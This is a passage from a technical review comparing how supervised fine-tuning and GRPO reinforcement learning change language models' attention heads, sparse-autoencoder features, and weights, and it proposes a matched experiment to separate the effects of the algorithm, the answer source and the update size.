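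This fits Park and colleagues' finding that few heads emerge under GRPO and that most of those later disappear. It fits less well with Rojas Nunez and colleagues' RL circuit, which lost nearly a third of the base circuit's heads, unless much of that turnover was noise. The OLMo study also has no SFT run for comparison. Mid-training uses essentially the same loss as SFT and concentrated the effects in a few heads, as SFT did for Rojas Nunez and colleagues. But it uses far more text, on a much wider range of subjects.

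### Does RL add abilities?

*DeepSeekMath* suggested that RL only makes right answers the model can already produce more likely, and Yue and colleagues (2025) made this suggestion the centre of a dispute. According to the summary in *Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025), they found that the base model already has the skills RL appears to add, which become visible when enough answers are sampled. On the other side, *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites work such as *ProRL* (2025), which reports that prolonged RL can extend the range of problems a model solves.

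Du and colleagues ran a small test with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They took 29 school word problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, but got right after RL. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the base model. 23.5% of these answers were correct, and the model solved every problem at least once. The base model could therefore already produce correct answers, and RL made them more likely. However, the problems were easy, and faulty reasoning can still lead to a correct final number.

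Failure in all 64 attempts would not have shown that the model could not produce an answer either, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing all 64. If RL raises the chance of solving a hard problem from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20, pass@64 rises from 6% to 96%. This looks like a new ability, although the base model could already solve the problem occasionally. The disagreement is therefore partly about how rare successes can be and still count as evidence of an existing ability.

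Both sides can be partly right because of how GRPO learns. It learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, so it has to start with problems the model sometimes solves. But as training on those problems improves the model, it may start to solve harder ones too. In the example above, a group of 16 answers would contain at least one right answer 1.6% of the time at first and 56% of the time later. Longer training could in this way extend the range of problems the model can solve.

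Two other experiments by Du and colleagues suggest that the balance between building new mechanisms and reusing old ones depends on problem difficulty and training time. On the easy GSM8K problems, giving a base model a few worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the RL model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised it from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL reached 61.4%. In another model, continuing RL for 2,000 steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, even when the grader ignored the format of the answer. Those accuracies would match 36 and 49 correct answers out of 120, so this gain needs a larger test.

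Qwen Pilot's *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that models trained with RL behave almost identically to their base models at most tokens. Inserting a small share of the RL model's tokens into the base model's answers recovered the gains from RL. So the base model could write most of a successful solution but needed the RL model's tokens at certain points. The experiment doesn't show how often the base model would have produced those tokens on its own.

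None of these results settles whether RL builds new mechanisms. A model could solve a new class of problems by combining old components, or solve familiar problems more reliably by using a new component. Researchers have to look inside the model to distinguish these cases, and several have done so at a finer level than attention heads.

### Features and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder, the kind of dictionary Park and colleagues used, approximates an activation as a sum of a few of the dictionary's directions, called features. Du and colleagues' autoencoder has 12,288 features and uses 32 for each activation. Features often respond to something recognisable, such as a line break or a refusal, whereas a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things.

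Two dictionaries trained separately on a base model and a fine-tuned one need not match, so feature 2,026 in one may have nothing to do with feature 2,026 in the other. A crosscoder solves this by training one dictionary on both models. It reads both models' activations on the same token, computes a single list of feature strengths $f_k$, and reconstructs each model's activation from its own version of the directions:

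$$\hat a^{\text{base}}=\sum_k f_k\,d_k^{\text{base}}+b^{\text{base}},\qquad \hat a^{\text{tuned}}=\sum_k f_k\,d_k^{\text{tuned}}+b^{\text{tuned}}$$

The lengths of the two directions show how much each model uses the feature. The normalised relative norm is the tuned model's share:

$$\text{NRN}_k=\frac{\lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}{\lVert d_k^{\text{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_k^{\text{tuned}}\rVert}$$

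A value of 0.5 means that both models use the feature equally, 1 means that only the tuned model uses it, and 0 means that only the base model does.

Crosscoders can exaggerate these differences. Training penalises the total length of the directions in use, to keep the number of active features small. In a simplified case with one feature, squared error and a penalty weight of 2, the best fit shortens each direction by 1. If the feature's true size is 5 in the tuned model and 1 in the base model, the fitted sizes are 4 and 0. The NRN is then 1 instead of 0.83, so a feature that the base model uses appears to be new. The BatchTopK crosscoder instead limits the number of active features directly. *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders* (Minder, 2025) used it to find features that do seem specific to a chat model, including several related to refusing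 requests.

### Crosscoders for SFT and GRPO

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of features. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B by SFT and by GRPO on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, starting each run from the base model. The SFT runs used worked solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model and a learning rate 50 times that of GRPO. They then trained one crosscoder on the base and SFT models and another on the base and GRPO models, using activations from the middle layer.

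Most features had an NRN of about 0.5 in both comparisons, so neither method replaced most of the base model's features. But after SFT, a substantial number of features had an NRN above 0.8, some of them close to 1, and some other features appeared only in the base model. GRPO led to few of either kind. Shi and colleagues plot these distributions but don't give counts for the extremes. A crosscoder trained on all three models together showed the same pattern, as did a repeat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

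The penalty used to train these crosscoders can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. That would affect both methods, so it doesn't explain why SFT has more extreme features, but it does mean SFT may have strengthened many of them rather than created them. The crosscoders' training text may also matter, because half of it came from DeepSeek-R1 reasoning traces, which probably resemble the solutions the SFT models learned to imitate.

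Shi and colleagues also compared each method's 50 most distinctive features at five points in training. SFT's list stabilised early, while GRPO's changed almost completely from one point to the next until near the end. They interpret this as GRPO continuing to explore. But if GRPO creates few distinctive features, most of its top 50 will be ordinary features with nearly equal scores, and small errors will change which ones make the list. They also used a separate crosscoder for each point in training. Shi and colleagues warn that feature numbers don't correspond across separately trained crosscoders, but don't explain how they matched the features here.

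### Did a few features cause the improvement?

GRPO training on mathematics alone also raised some scores on general questions. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing among five options would give, and 50.5% after GRPO. The larger base model scored 77.6% before GRPO and 76.1% after. Part of the smaller model's gain may therefore come from learning to handle the question format.

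To find the cause, Shi and colleagues selected questions that the base model got wrong and the GRPO model got right. They found 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger that were more active in the GRPO model than in the base model on these questions in all five general benchmarks. Setting these features to zero made the GRPO models fail 14–46% of the selected questions, and fixing them at a high value made the base models answer some of those questions correctly.

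The choice of questions makes these results hard to interpret, because the GRPO model starts at 100% on them and the base model at 0%. Any disturbance can therefore only lower the GRPO model's score and raise the base model's. A base model that switched to random guessing would appear to improve. The table compares the reported gains with the scores that guessing would give. Shi and colleagues did not use the last two benchmarks to choose the features.

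| Benchmark | Guessing | Gain, Qwen3-4B-Base | Gain, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 36.3 | 12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 36.0 | 24.4 |
| SciQ | 25% | 38.0 | 55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | about 25% | 33.3 | 40.0 |
| LogiQA | 25% | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| PIQA | 50% | 28.2 | 32.9 |

The larger model's gain on SciQ is well above what guessing would produce. The gains on the two new benchmarks, which are the best test of whether the features are general, are no better than guessing. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with random features and no scores on questions that the base model already answered correctly. Both would help show whether the features really improve performance.

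### RL through a fixed dictionary

Du and colleagues avoided having to match features by training one autoencoder on activations from the base model and all its RL checkpoints. In their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, most of the change over 600 steps of GRPO involved about ten features. The largest change in layer 27, the last of the model's 28 layers, was nearly five times the largest in layer 6. The features that became stronger respond to arithmetic operators, LaTeX markers and breaks between steps, while those that became weaker respond to things such as the objects and units in a problem.

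The reward required a correct answer inside a specified wrapper, such as a box. Du and colleagues therefore measured accuracy with and without this requirement, and tried adding the strengthened features to the base model.

| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Correct in any format | Used the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
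| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Adding the features reproduced the effect of RL, but that effect was mostly on format. RL raised accuracy by only 3.3 points when answers in any format were counted. The abstract says the added features recover around 80% of RL's gain, but in these results they recover slightly more than 100%.

A different group of features matters to the arithmetic. Removing these from the RL model lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a group of format features changed it by less than one point. Removing random groups of the same size also had almost no effect. The arithmetic features are active in some of the base model's rare correct solutions, so RL did not create them. They stay active throughout the RL model's solutions but fade during the base model's. Forcing them to be active in the base model recovered only 6 of the 34 points that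 RL had added in that experiment, which suggests the model has to activate them at the right times. Tests on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters were inconclusive.

A fixed dictionary can detect change only in the directions it contains, and this one left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained. The finding that RL mostly adjusts existing features is therefore partly a result of searching only those directions. Du and colleagues designed an artificial task to test whether RL can create new features, but report no results from it.

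### SFT through the base model's dictionary

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks and examined each version with dictionaries trained on the original model. After 2,000 examples of judging whether one sentence follows from another, activations in layer 22 still had a cosine similarity of 0.960 with the original ones, but the similarity of the feature strengths had fallen to 0.557. On GSM8K, the figures were 0.968 and 0.708.

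Both measurements can be right. Suppose an activation has a part of size 10 that doesn't depend on the text, and three features at right angles to it. If the feature strengths are (1, 1, 0) before training and (1, 0, 1) afterwards, the whole activations have a similarity of 0.99, but the features have a similarity of only 0.5. High similarity between activations is therefore poor evidence that training changed little. Feature similarity can exaggerate the change, though, because a feature that falls just below its threshold disappears completely. Chopra didn't test how much a random change of the same size would alter the features, or train a model with RL for comparison.

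Chopra also reports that fine-tuning disturbed features unrelated to the task, such as code features in a model trained on sentence logic. This finding rests on very few features. The 40% share for code in that case is four features out of ten. The claim that safety training mainly affects early layers has even weaker support. The method takes ten features for each unusual direction of change, so the counts of 30 features in an early layer and 10 in a late one only mean that it found three such directions in the early layer and one in the late layer.

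*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models*, a 2025 NeurIPS workshop paper, reports that SFT on worked reasoning repurposes features that the base and trained models share, and suppresses features that only the base model uses. The model did not learn to reason when the researchers prevented training from changing the shared features, but it did when they protected the base-only features instead. They conclude that the suppression is unnecessary damage, which would help explain why SFT harms other abilities.

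The base-only features in Shi and colleagues' crosscoders fit this account. But most features are shared, so blocking changes to them may simply block most learning. A fair test would block changes to equal numbers of shared and base-only features, matched for how active they are.

### Do reasoning features track wording?

Some studies identify reasoning features by the words that activate them, such as "Wait" for self-correction or "But" for considering an alternative. Shi and colleagues object that this assumes a close link between a feature's function and particular words. A distilled model writes such words often, so a feature that only detects "Wait" could look like a new capacity for self-correction. This concern applies to *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, which reports that the directions for self-reflection and other kinds of reasoning in distilled models differ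 significantly from those in their base models. The difference might lie in the reasoning, the wording, or both. Testing the directions on ordinary text with "Wait" inserted, and on real corrections with it removed, would help distinguish these possibilities.

The strongest evidence of reuse concerns backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Mechanisms in Base Models* found a direction in the base model Llama-3.1-8B that causes backtracking when added to the activations of the model's distilled version. Its effects could not be trivially explained by individual tokens. This suggests that distillation repurposed something the base model already represented, although the paper attributes only part of the behaviour to this direction.

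Du and colleagues' results support both sides. Their arithmetic features affected calculation in a way that their format features did not, so some features do more than track wording. But most of the features that RL strengthened in the same model concerned the answer's layout. Counting changed features would therefore have been a misleading measure of how much the model's reasoning had changed.

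### Do the heads and features agree?

Evidence from both heads and features indicates that SFT and RL leave much of the base model in place, and that SFT usually changes more than RL does. The new heads and distinctive features appeared early and stayed under SFT, but came and went under GRPO. Noise could account for some of the GRPO turnover in both heads and features.

*Ghost Heads Across Training* describes a diffuse effect of RL, whereas Du and colleagues found most of the change in about ten features. Both can be true, because many heads can contribute to the same feature. If 100 heads each add 0.01 to one feature, the feature rises by 1 while every head changes very little, so researchers would see a large change only if they measured features rather than individual heads.

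A feature shows what the residual stream contains at one layer, but not which heads put it there or which later components use it. SFT could produce a new feature by combining the outputs of existing heads, and RL could keep an old feature but change which heads produce it. None of these studies traced features to heads in an SFT model and an RL model with the same base, so the evidence about features and the evidence about heads support each other only loosely. Tracing them would show whether the features specific to SFT come from new connections or from stronger versions of connections the base model already had.

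## Is the difference caused by the algorithm, the data or the size of the updates?

SFT usually changes more of a model than RL does, but the runs behind this finding differ in more than the training objective. In most of them, another model wrote the answers for SFT, and the SFT learning rate was often 40 or 50 times the RL learning rate. The objective, the source of the answers and the size of the updates could each explain why different heads and features appear after SFT and RL. Most attempts to separate these causes have measured weights, outputs or accuracy rather than circuits.

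### Which weights move?

In *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, Rajani, Gema and colleagues trained OLMo-2-1124-7B-Instruct by SFT and by GRPO on the same school-level mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers used for SFT. At 20 points in each run, the researchers measured how far every attention and MLP matrix had moved from its starting values.

The query and key matrices changed most under both methods, especially in the middle layers. These matrices determine which positions a head reads from, rather than what it passes on. Rajani and colleagues suggest that GRPO may train heads to attend to different tokens while still passing on the same kind of information. A circuit could then behave differently after training even if it contained the same heads.

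SFT moved the matrices much further than GRPO did and made larger changes to MLPs around the middle of the network. Earlier research has linked such MLPs to factual recall, and the SFT model lost more of its general knowledge, so Rajani and colleagues proposed that SFT had overwritten stored facts. To test this, they froze the MLPs in layers 20 to 26, which they had chosen using a causal test of factual recall, and repeated the SFT run. The score on GPQA Diamond, part of the GPQA science test, rose above the base model's, but the other knowledge tests showed no such benefit. The frozen layers were in the upper part of the network, so the experiment did not directly target the middle-layer changes it was meant to explain.

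In another experiment, training only the query and key matrices lowered the MATH-500 score below the base model's, so updating just the matrices that changed most was not enough. Both freezing experiments used SFT, and GRPO may depend on these matrices more or less than SFT does.

Rajani and colleagues used a learning rate of about 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000001 for GRPO. They warn that rates this different must cause different internal changes, whatever the algorithm. When they raised GRPO's rate to 0.00001, the accuracy reward collapsed after about 100 steps. Tighter limits on each update made training slightly more stable, but the model then did worse on every benchmark. The base model had also been trained with RL before the experiment, which may have left GRPO with less to change.

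### Does RL change only a few weights?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after each stage of post-training. It counted a weight as unchanged if its value moved by no more than 0.00001. RL, which in this paper includes DPO and similar preference methods, left 68.5–96.0% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left 6–15%.

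Changing a small share of the weights can still change a circuit a lot. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changed weights were spread almost evenly across the layers and the matrices within them. If a head's query matrix has 500,000 weights and RL changes 20% of them, 100,000 weights have changed, which is enough to change which tokens the head attends to. RL could alter every head in the model this way.

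Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. With PRIME, an RL method that also rewards intermediate steps, the restricted run scored 72.2% on MATH-500, compared with 69.8% for the full run, so updating the other weights was evidently unnecessary. Every weight in the restricted model also lay within 0.0001 of its value in the full model. However, many of the changes that RL makes may be smaller than that, so the two runs could still have changed the weights differently.

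In two RL runs that differed only in their random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues take this as a sign that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork that RL acts on.

### How rounding hides small updates

Most of these models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format precise to only two or three significant digits. An update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight disappears in rounding, as *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains. For a weight of 0.02, the limit is about 0.00008. Adam, the usual optimiser, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. At a learning rate of 0.000003, common in RL, the stored weight would change only after about 26 steps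 in the same direction. At 0.00005, a typical rate for SFT, it would change after two.

Two experiments confirm that the number format and the learning rate affect how many weights appear unchanged. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in float32, a more precise format, the models performed the same but had almost no unchanged weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) raised the learning rate for RL in *The Path Not Taken*, and most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. The share of unchanged weights is therefore a poor measure of how selective RL is.

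Zhu and colleagues still think that RL favours certain weights. They point out that common training software keeps a float32 copy of the weights, in which small updates add up over many steps, so a weight that looks unchanged at the end must have moved very little in total. With a measure designed for bfloat16, they found that RL left 36–92% of weights unchanged and SFT 0.6–18.8%. In five RL runs from the same base model, the changed weights again overlapped more than they would by chance.

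But rounding can produce such an overlap without any shared subnetwork, because a small weight needs only a small update to change visibly. Suppose half the weights are small and have a 60% chance of changing visibly in any run, while the other half are large and have a 10% chance. Each run would change 35% of the weights. About 53% of the weights changed in one run would also change in another, even though the two runs shared only the sizes of the original weights. This is close to what Mukherjee and colleagues found. Zhu and colleagues confirm that visible changes fall on small weights more often than chance would predict.

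Zhu and colleagues also rearranged the weights of two layers without changing the model's behaviour. When they trained the rearranged model, the overlap between the weights that changed and those that changed in an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers and stayed high elsewhere. The location of the changes therefore depends on the original weights, not only on the training data. The experiment does not show which property of the weights matters, because rotating a matrix also changes which of its entries are small.

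### Does RL avoid the most influential weights?

Any weight matrix can be broken down into directions, ranked by how strongly the matrix amplifies inputs along each one. Zhu and colleagues rebuilt each matrix from only its strongest directions and called the largest entries in the rebuilt matrix "principal weights". Earlier work had found that disturbing these weights sharply damages reasoning. Visible changes under RL fell on principal weights less often than chance. RL also barely rotated the strongest directions, while SFT rotated them substantially.

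Their theory starts from the KL divergence between the model before and after one step. For a small change $\Delta$ in the weights, it is approximately

$$D_{\text{KL}}\approx\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the model's output probabilities are to changes in each direction. If a step may change the outputs by at most 0.005, the weights can move by 0.1 along a direction with a sensitivity of 1, but by only 0.01 along one with a sensitivity of 100. A method that keeps the outputs close to their previous values should therefore make its larger movements in directions to which the outputs are less sensitive.

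This does not yet distinguish RL from SFT, because a small enough step keeps the model's outputs close to what they were under any objective. Zhu and colleagues argue that RL reweights answers the model already gives, while SFT can pull the model towards answers far from its own. Their theory therefore attributes the difference in weights to the source of the answers.

Some evidence suggests that these patterns are more than a by-product of learning rates. When Zhu and colleagues let RL train only the principal weights, half of the total, the model learned slowly and scored worse. When they froze only the principal weights that weren't small, leaving about 70% of all weights to train, the model did about as well as with full RL. They used these restrictions only with RL, so the results don't show that SFT needs the principal weights.

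Their comparison also includes SFT and RL models trained separately from Qwen3-14B-Base and matched on mathematics scores. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged, while GRPO left 68.3% unchanged. Because the scores were matched, this difference isn't simply a result of one model having learned more, but the matching doesn't control for learning rates or training answers. The pattern of stable directions also appeared in models trained with DPO, which normally uses a fixed set of answers, so the pattern doesn't require sampling new answers throughout training.

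*Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports a less clear contrast in where the changes fall. It finds that both methods concentrate updates in the intermediate layers, but that SFT also substantially changes the output head, the final matrix that produces the logits. Changes there could make the words a teacher uses most often more likely without altering any attention head.

### Who wrote the answers?

Suppose a model answers a question with right answer A 40% of the time, right answer B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer the other 50%. If we train it on its own right answers, it moves towards giving A 80% of the time and B 20%. The KL divergence of this new distribution from the original is 0.69. If we instead train it on the answers of a teacher that always writes B, it moves towards giving B every time, and the divergence is 2.30. Both models end up always right, but the one trained on the teacher's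 answers has moved more than three times as far by this measure.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that contain only right answers, the one obtained by filtering out the model's wrong answers has the smallest divergence from the original model. They also prove that repeated RL steps lead to the solution closest to the original model that the model can represent, under idealised conditions that neural networks do not fully meet.

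To find out which part of RL matters in practice, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with four objectives.

| | Answers sampled from the model during training | Answers from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 1–0 Reinforce | SFT |
| Right and wrong answers | GRPO | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to online rejection sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled as the model changes. SimPO is a preference method related to DPO. In this experiment, it trained the model to prefer the SFT answers over wrong answers from another model.

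1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. At the same score on the new task, GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce, which used the model's own answers, stayed closer to the base model's outputs and forgot less. This is the best evidence that the source of the answers matters more than whether developers call the method RL. It also contradicts Lai and colleagues' explanation that RL resists forgetting because it uses wrong answers.

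Differences in learning rate are unlikely to explain the result. Shenfeld and colleagues tried rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for SFT and SimPO and from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for RL, so the ranges overlapped. They compared each method's best trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but did not match the models by how far their weights had moved.

In a smaller experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a simple image classifier to name any digit with the same parity as the one pictured, so "2" was a correct answer for a picture of a 6. They calculated which always-correct labels were closest to the network's original predictions, and SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. SFT on answers from an RL-trained model also matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. Fresh sampling therefore seems useful mainly because it supplies answers close to what the model would already have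 written, and a well-chosen fixed set can do the same.

Mukherjee and colleagues found a similar pattern in the weights. The source of the training answers predicts the share of weights left unchanged much better than the label "SFT" or "RL" does. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, or 69.4% when sampling and training were repeated in rounds. DPO on answers from other sources left only about 7% unchanged, much like ordinary SFT, but DPO after SFT on the same data left 81.4% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO barely changed the share, from 69.8% to 68.8%. The comparison mixes several base models and training recipes, and rounding affects all the figures.

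The size of the weight change predicted forgetting poorly. In the image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change accounted for 34–58%. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71%. But divergence may not predict changes in circuits. Rojas Nunez and colleagues' RL model kept more heads than their SFT model despite a larger reported divergence.

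### Is GRPO a form of filtered SFT?

If training on a model's own correct answers behaves like GRPO, the two objectives may be nearly the same. To derive their claim that GRPO amounts to a repeated form of SFT, Samineni and colleagues drop the KL penalty and assume that the probability ratios stay within the clipping range. If the model makes one update per batch, the gradient for a question with right-or-wrong rewards is then

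$$\frac{1}{G}\left[\hat A^{+}\sum_{\text{right}}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)+\hat A^{-}\sum_{\text{wrong}}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)\right]$$

If a share $p$ of the answers is right, the weights are

$$\hat A^{+}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad \hat A^{-}=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

The first sum is SFT on the right answers, and the second is SFT in reverse on the wrong ones. Samineni and colleagues' simplified method, filtered iterative SFT, keeps both sums but weights right and wrong answers equally.

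When half the answers are right, GRPO gives right answers a weight of +1 and wrong answers −1, and the methods agree. They diverge on harder questions. If one answer in eight is right, GRPO gives it a weight of 2.65 and each wrong answer −0.38, so the right answer counts as much as the seven wrong ones together. With equal weights per answer, the wrong answers would together count seven times as much as the right one. The derivation therefore shows that GRPO is a weighted form of supervised training on sampled answers, but the claim that the weights are unimportant depends on the experiments.

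The table gives some of their results as the percentage of problems solved. In Countdown, the model must combine a few numbers to reach a target. The Llama model was trained on GSM8K and then tested on MATH-500.

| Model and test | Filtered SFT, right answers only | Filtered SFT, right and wrong answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 51.7 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 44.0 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
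| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 75.0 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 53.6 | 65.9 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GSM8K | 82.0 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 34.0 |

Most of the GSM8K scores are close, but GSM8K is a weak test of the training objective here. A version trained only on wrong answers scored about as well as the others with the two Qwen models (55.3% and 76.0%), but scored zero on Countdown. The base models' GSM8K scores also suggest that much of the gain came from answer format. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a model already trained for mathematics, solved almost none of the problems before this training and 82.4% after GRPO.

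The Countdown results are a clearer sign that training on wrong answers can matter. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 12 points lower when trained only on correct answers than with filtered SFT on both correct and wrong answers, and 18 points lower than with GRPO. But the smaller model did best without wrong answers, so their value may depend on the model, or the results may vary considerably between runs.

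The MATH-500 scores fit the claim of equivalence least well. GRPO and filtered SFT on both kinds of answer scored one point apart on GSM8K, the training task, but 15 points apart on MATH-500, where GRPO fell below the base model's 40.8%. A bad run could explain this. If the gap is real, the models learned considerably different things despite their similar scores on GSM8K.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) later found a larger difference on the training task too. It compares GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on a model's own correct answers, using the same questions for both. GRPO scored 77.8% on one set of questions, 10.9 points more than a tuned version of rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Repeating the sampling and training in rounds reduced the gap to 7.7 points (95% interval roughly 4 to 12). On a test from outside the training distribution, the difference was too small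 to distinguish from zero. GRPO kept a similar advantage on a set where it had sampled no more answers than rejection-sampling fine-tuning, so extra sampling can't explain the advantage.

Fresh samples closed about three points of the eleven-point gap. The rest could come from GRPO's use of wrong answers, its weighting of questions by difficulty, or even more frequent sampling. These results are compatible with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that wrong answers had little effect on forgetting. The parts of the procedure that improve accuracy on a new task may differ from those that preserve old abilities, and either could shape the circuits.

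### The matched experiment

An experiment could separate the causes by training one base model in three ways on the same questions: SFT on a stronger model's answers, SFT on the model's own correct answers, and GRPO. If the own-answer SFT sampled new answers as often as GRPO does, the two would differ only in their use of wrong answers and in how they weight each answer. The two kinds of SFT would differ only in which model wrote the answers.

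All three training runs should use only questions that the base model sometimes gets right. Otherwise, SFT on outside answers would include questions from which the other two runs learn nothing, and a difference in circuits might come from those extra questions. The answers should also follow the same format, since heads that respond to an opening marker could otherwise be mistaken for heads that do mathematics.

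The researchers would then need an SFT model and a GRPO model that match in both task score and how far their weights moved during training. A single run of each method is unlikely to produce such a pair. For example, SFT might reach a score of 60% after moving the weights by 0.8% of their original length (the square root of the sum of their squares), and GRPO after moving them by 0.1%. Training at several learning rates and saving many checkpoints would give more pairs to choose from. The weights should be in float32 so that rounding doesn't hide part of the movement. If no pair matches on both measures, the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the method from the effect of the size of its updates.

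Matching can also remove part of the effect under study. If SFT on outside answers changes circuits because it moves the weights further, comparing only models whose weights have moved equally far would hide this. The researchers should therefore also compare each method at its best ordinary settings, matching only the score. They should record the KL divergence from the base model but not match it, because the source of the answers may affect the circuit partly through this divergence.

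Each method needs at least four seeds for a simple significance test to reach a $p$-value below 0.05. The test would shuffle the labels "SFT" and "GRPO" among the models and count how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. With three models per method, there are only ten ways to divide them into two groups, so the smallest possible $p$-value is 0.1. With four per method, there are 35 ways and the minimum is about 0.03. With five, there are 126 ways and the minimum is about 0.008.

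Circuit discovery should use the same prompts for every model, with repeated runs to measure its noise. Suppose that circuits from two seeds of the same method have an average overlap of 0.60. Here are some invented results for the matched models:

| Outside-answer SFT and own-answer SFT | Own-answer SFT and GRPO | Outside-answer SFT and GRPO | Most likely cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
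| 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.45 | the source of the answers |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | GRPO's objective |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.35 | both |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | neither |

The meaning of the last row would depend on whether the circuits had differed at ordinary settings. If they had, and the difference disappeared after matching, the size of the updates would be the likely cause. If they had not, the choice of method would have no detectable effect on the circuit for this model and task, and the differences in earlier studies might come from their prompts or from noise.

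The researchers should also swap head outputs between the models, since a head that appears in both circuits may function differently in each. If SFT on the model's own answers and GRPO produce the same circuit with interchangeable heads, GRPO's objective has no special effect on the mechanism.

Several groups have run parts of this experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one base model with all three methods and compared outputs and forgetting at equal task scores. They also compared the internal representations of the SFT and RL models. Zhu and colleagues examined the weights of an SFT model and an RL model with matched mathematics scores. Samineni and colleagues compared the accuracy of own-answer SFT with that of GRPO, and *Is it RL or Data?* made the same comparison.

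Their results make the source of the answers the best-supported cause, so the first row of the table seems the most likely outcome. The main reason for doubt is that GRPO is more accurate than own-answer SFT. This gap also makes the two harder to compare, because if own-answer SFT can't reach GRPO's final score, the researchers would have to use an earlier GRPO checkpoint, from before GRPO made the changes that account for its advantage.
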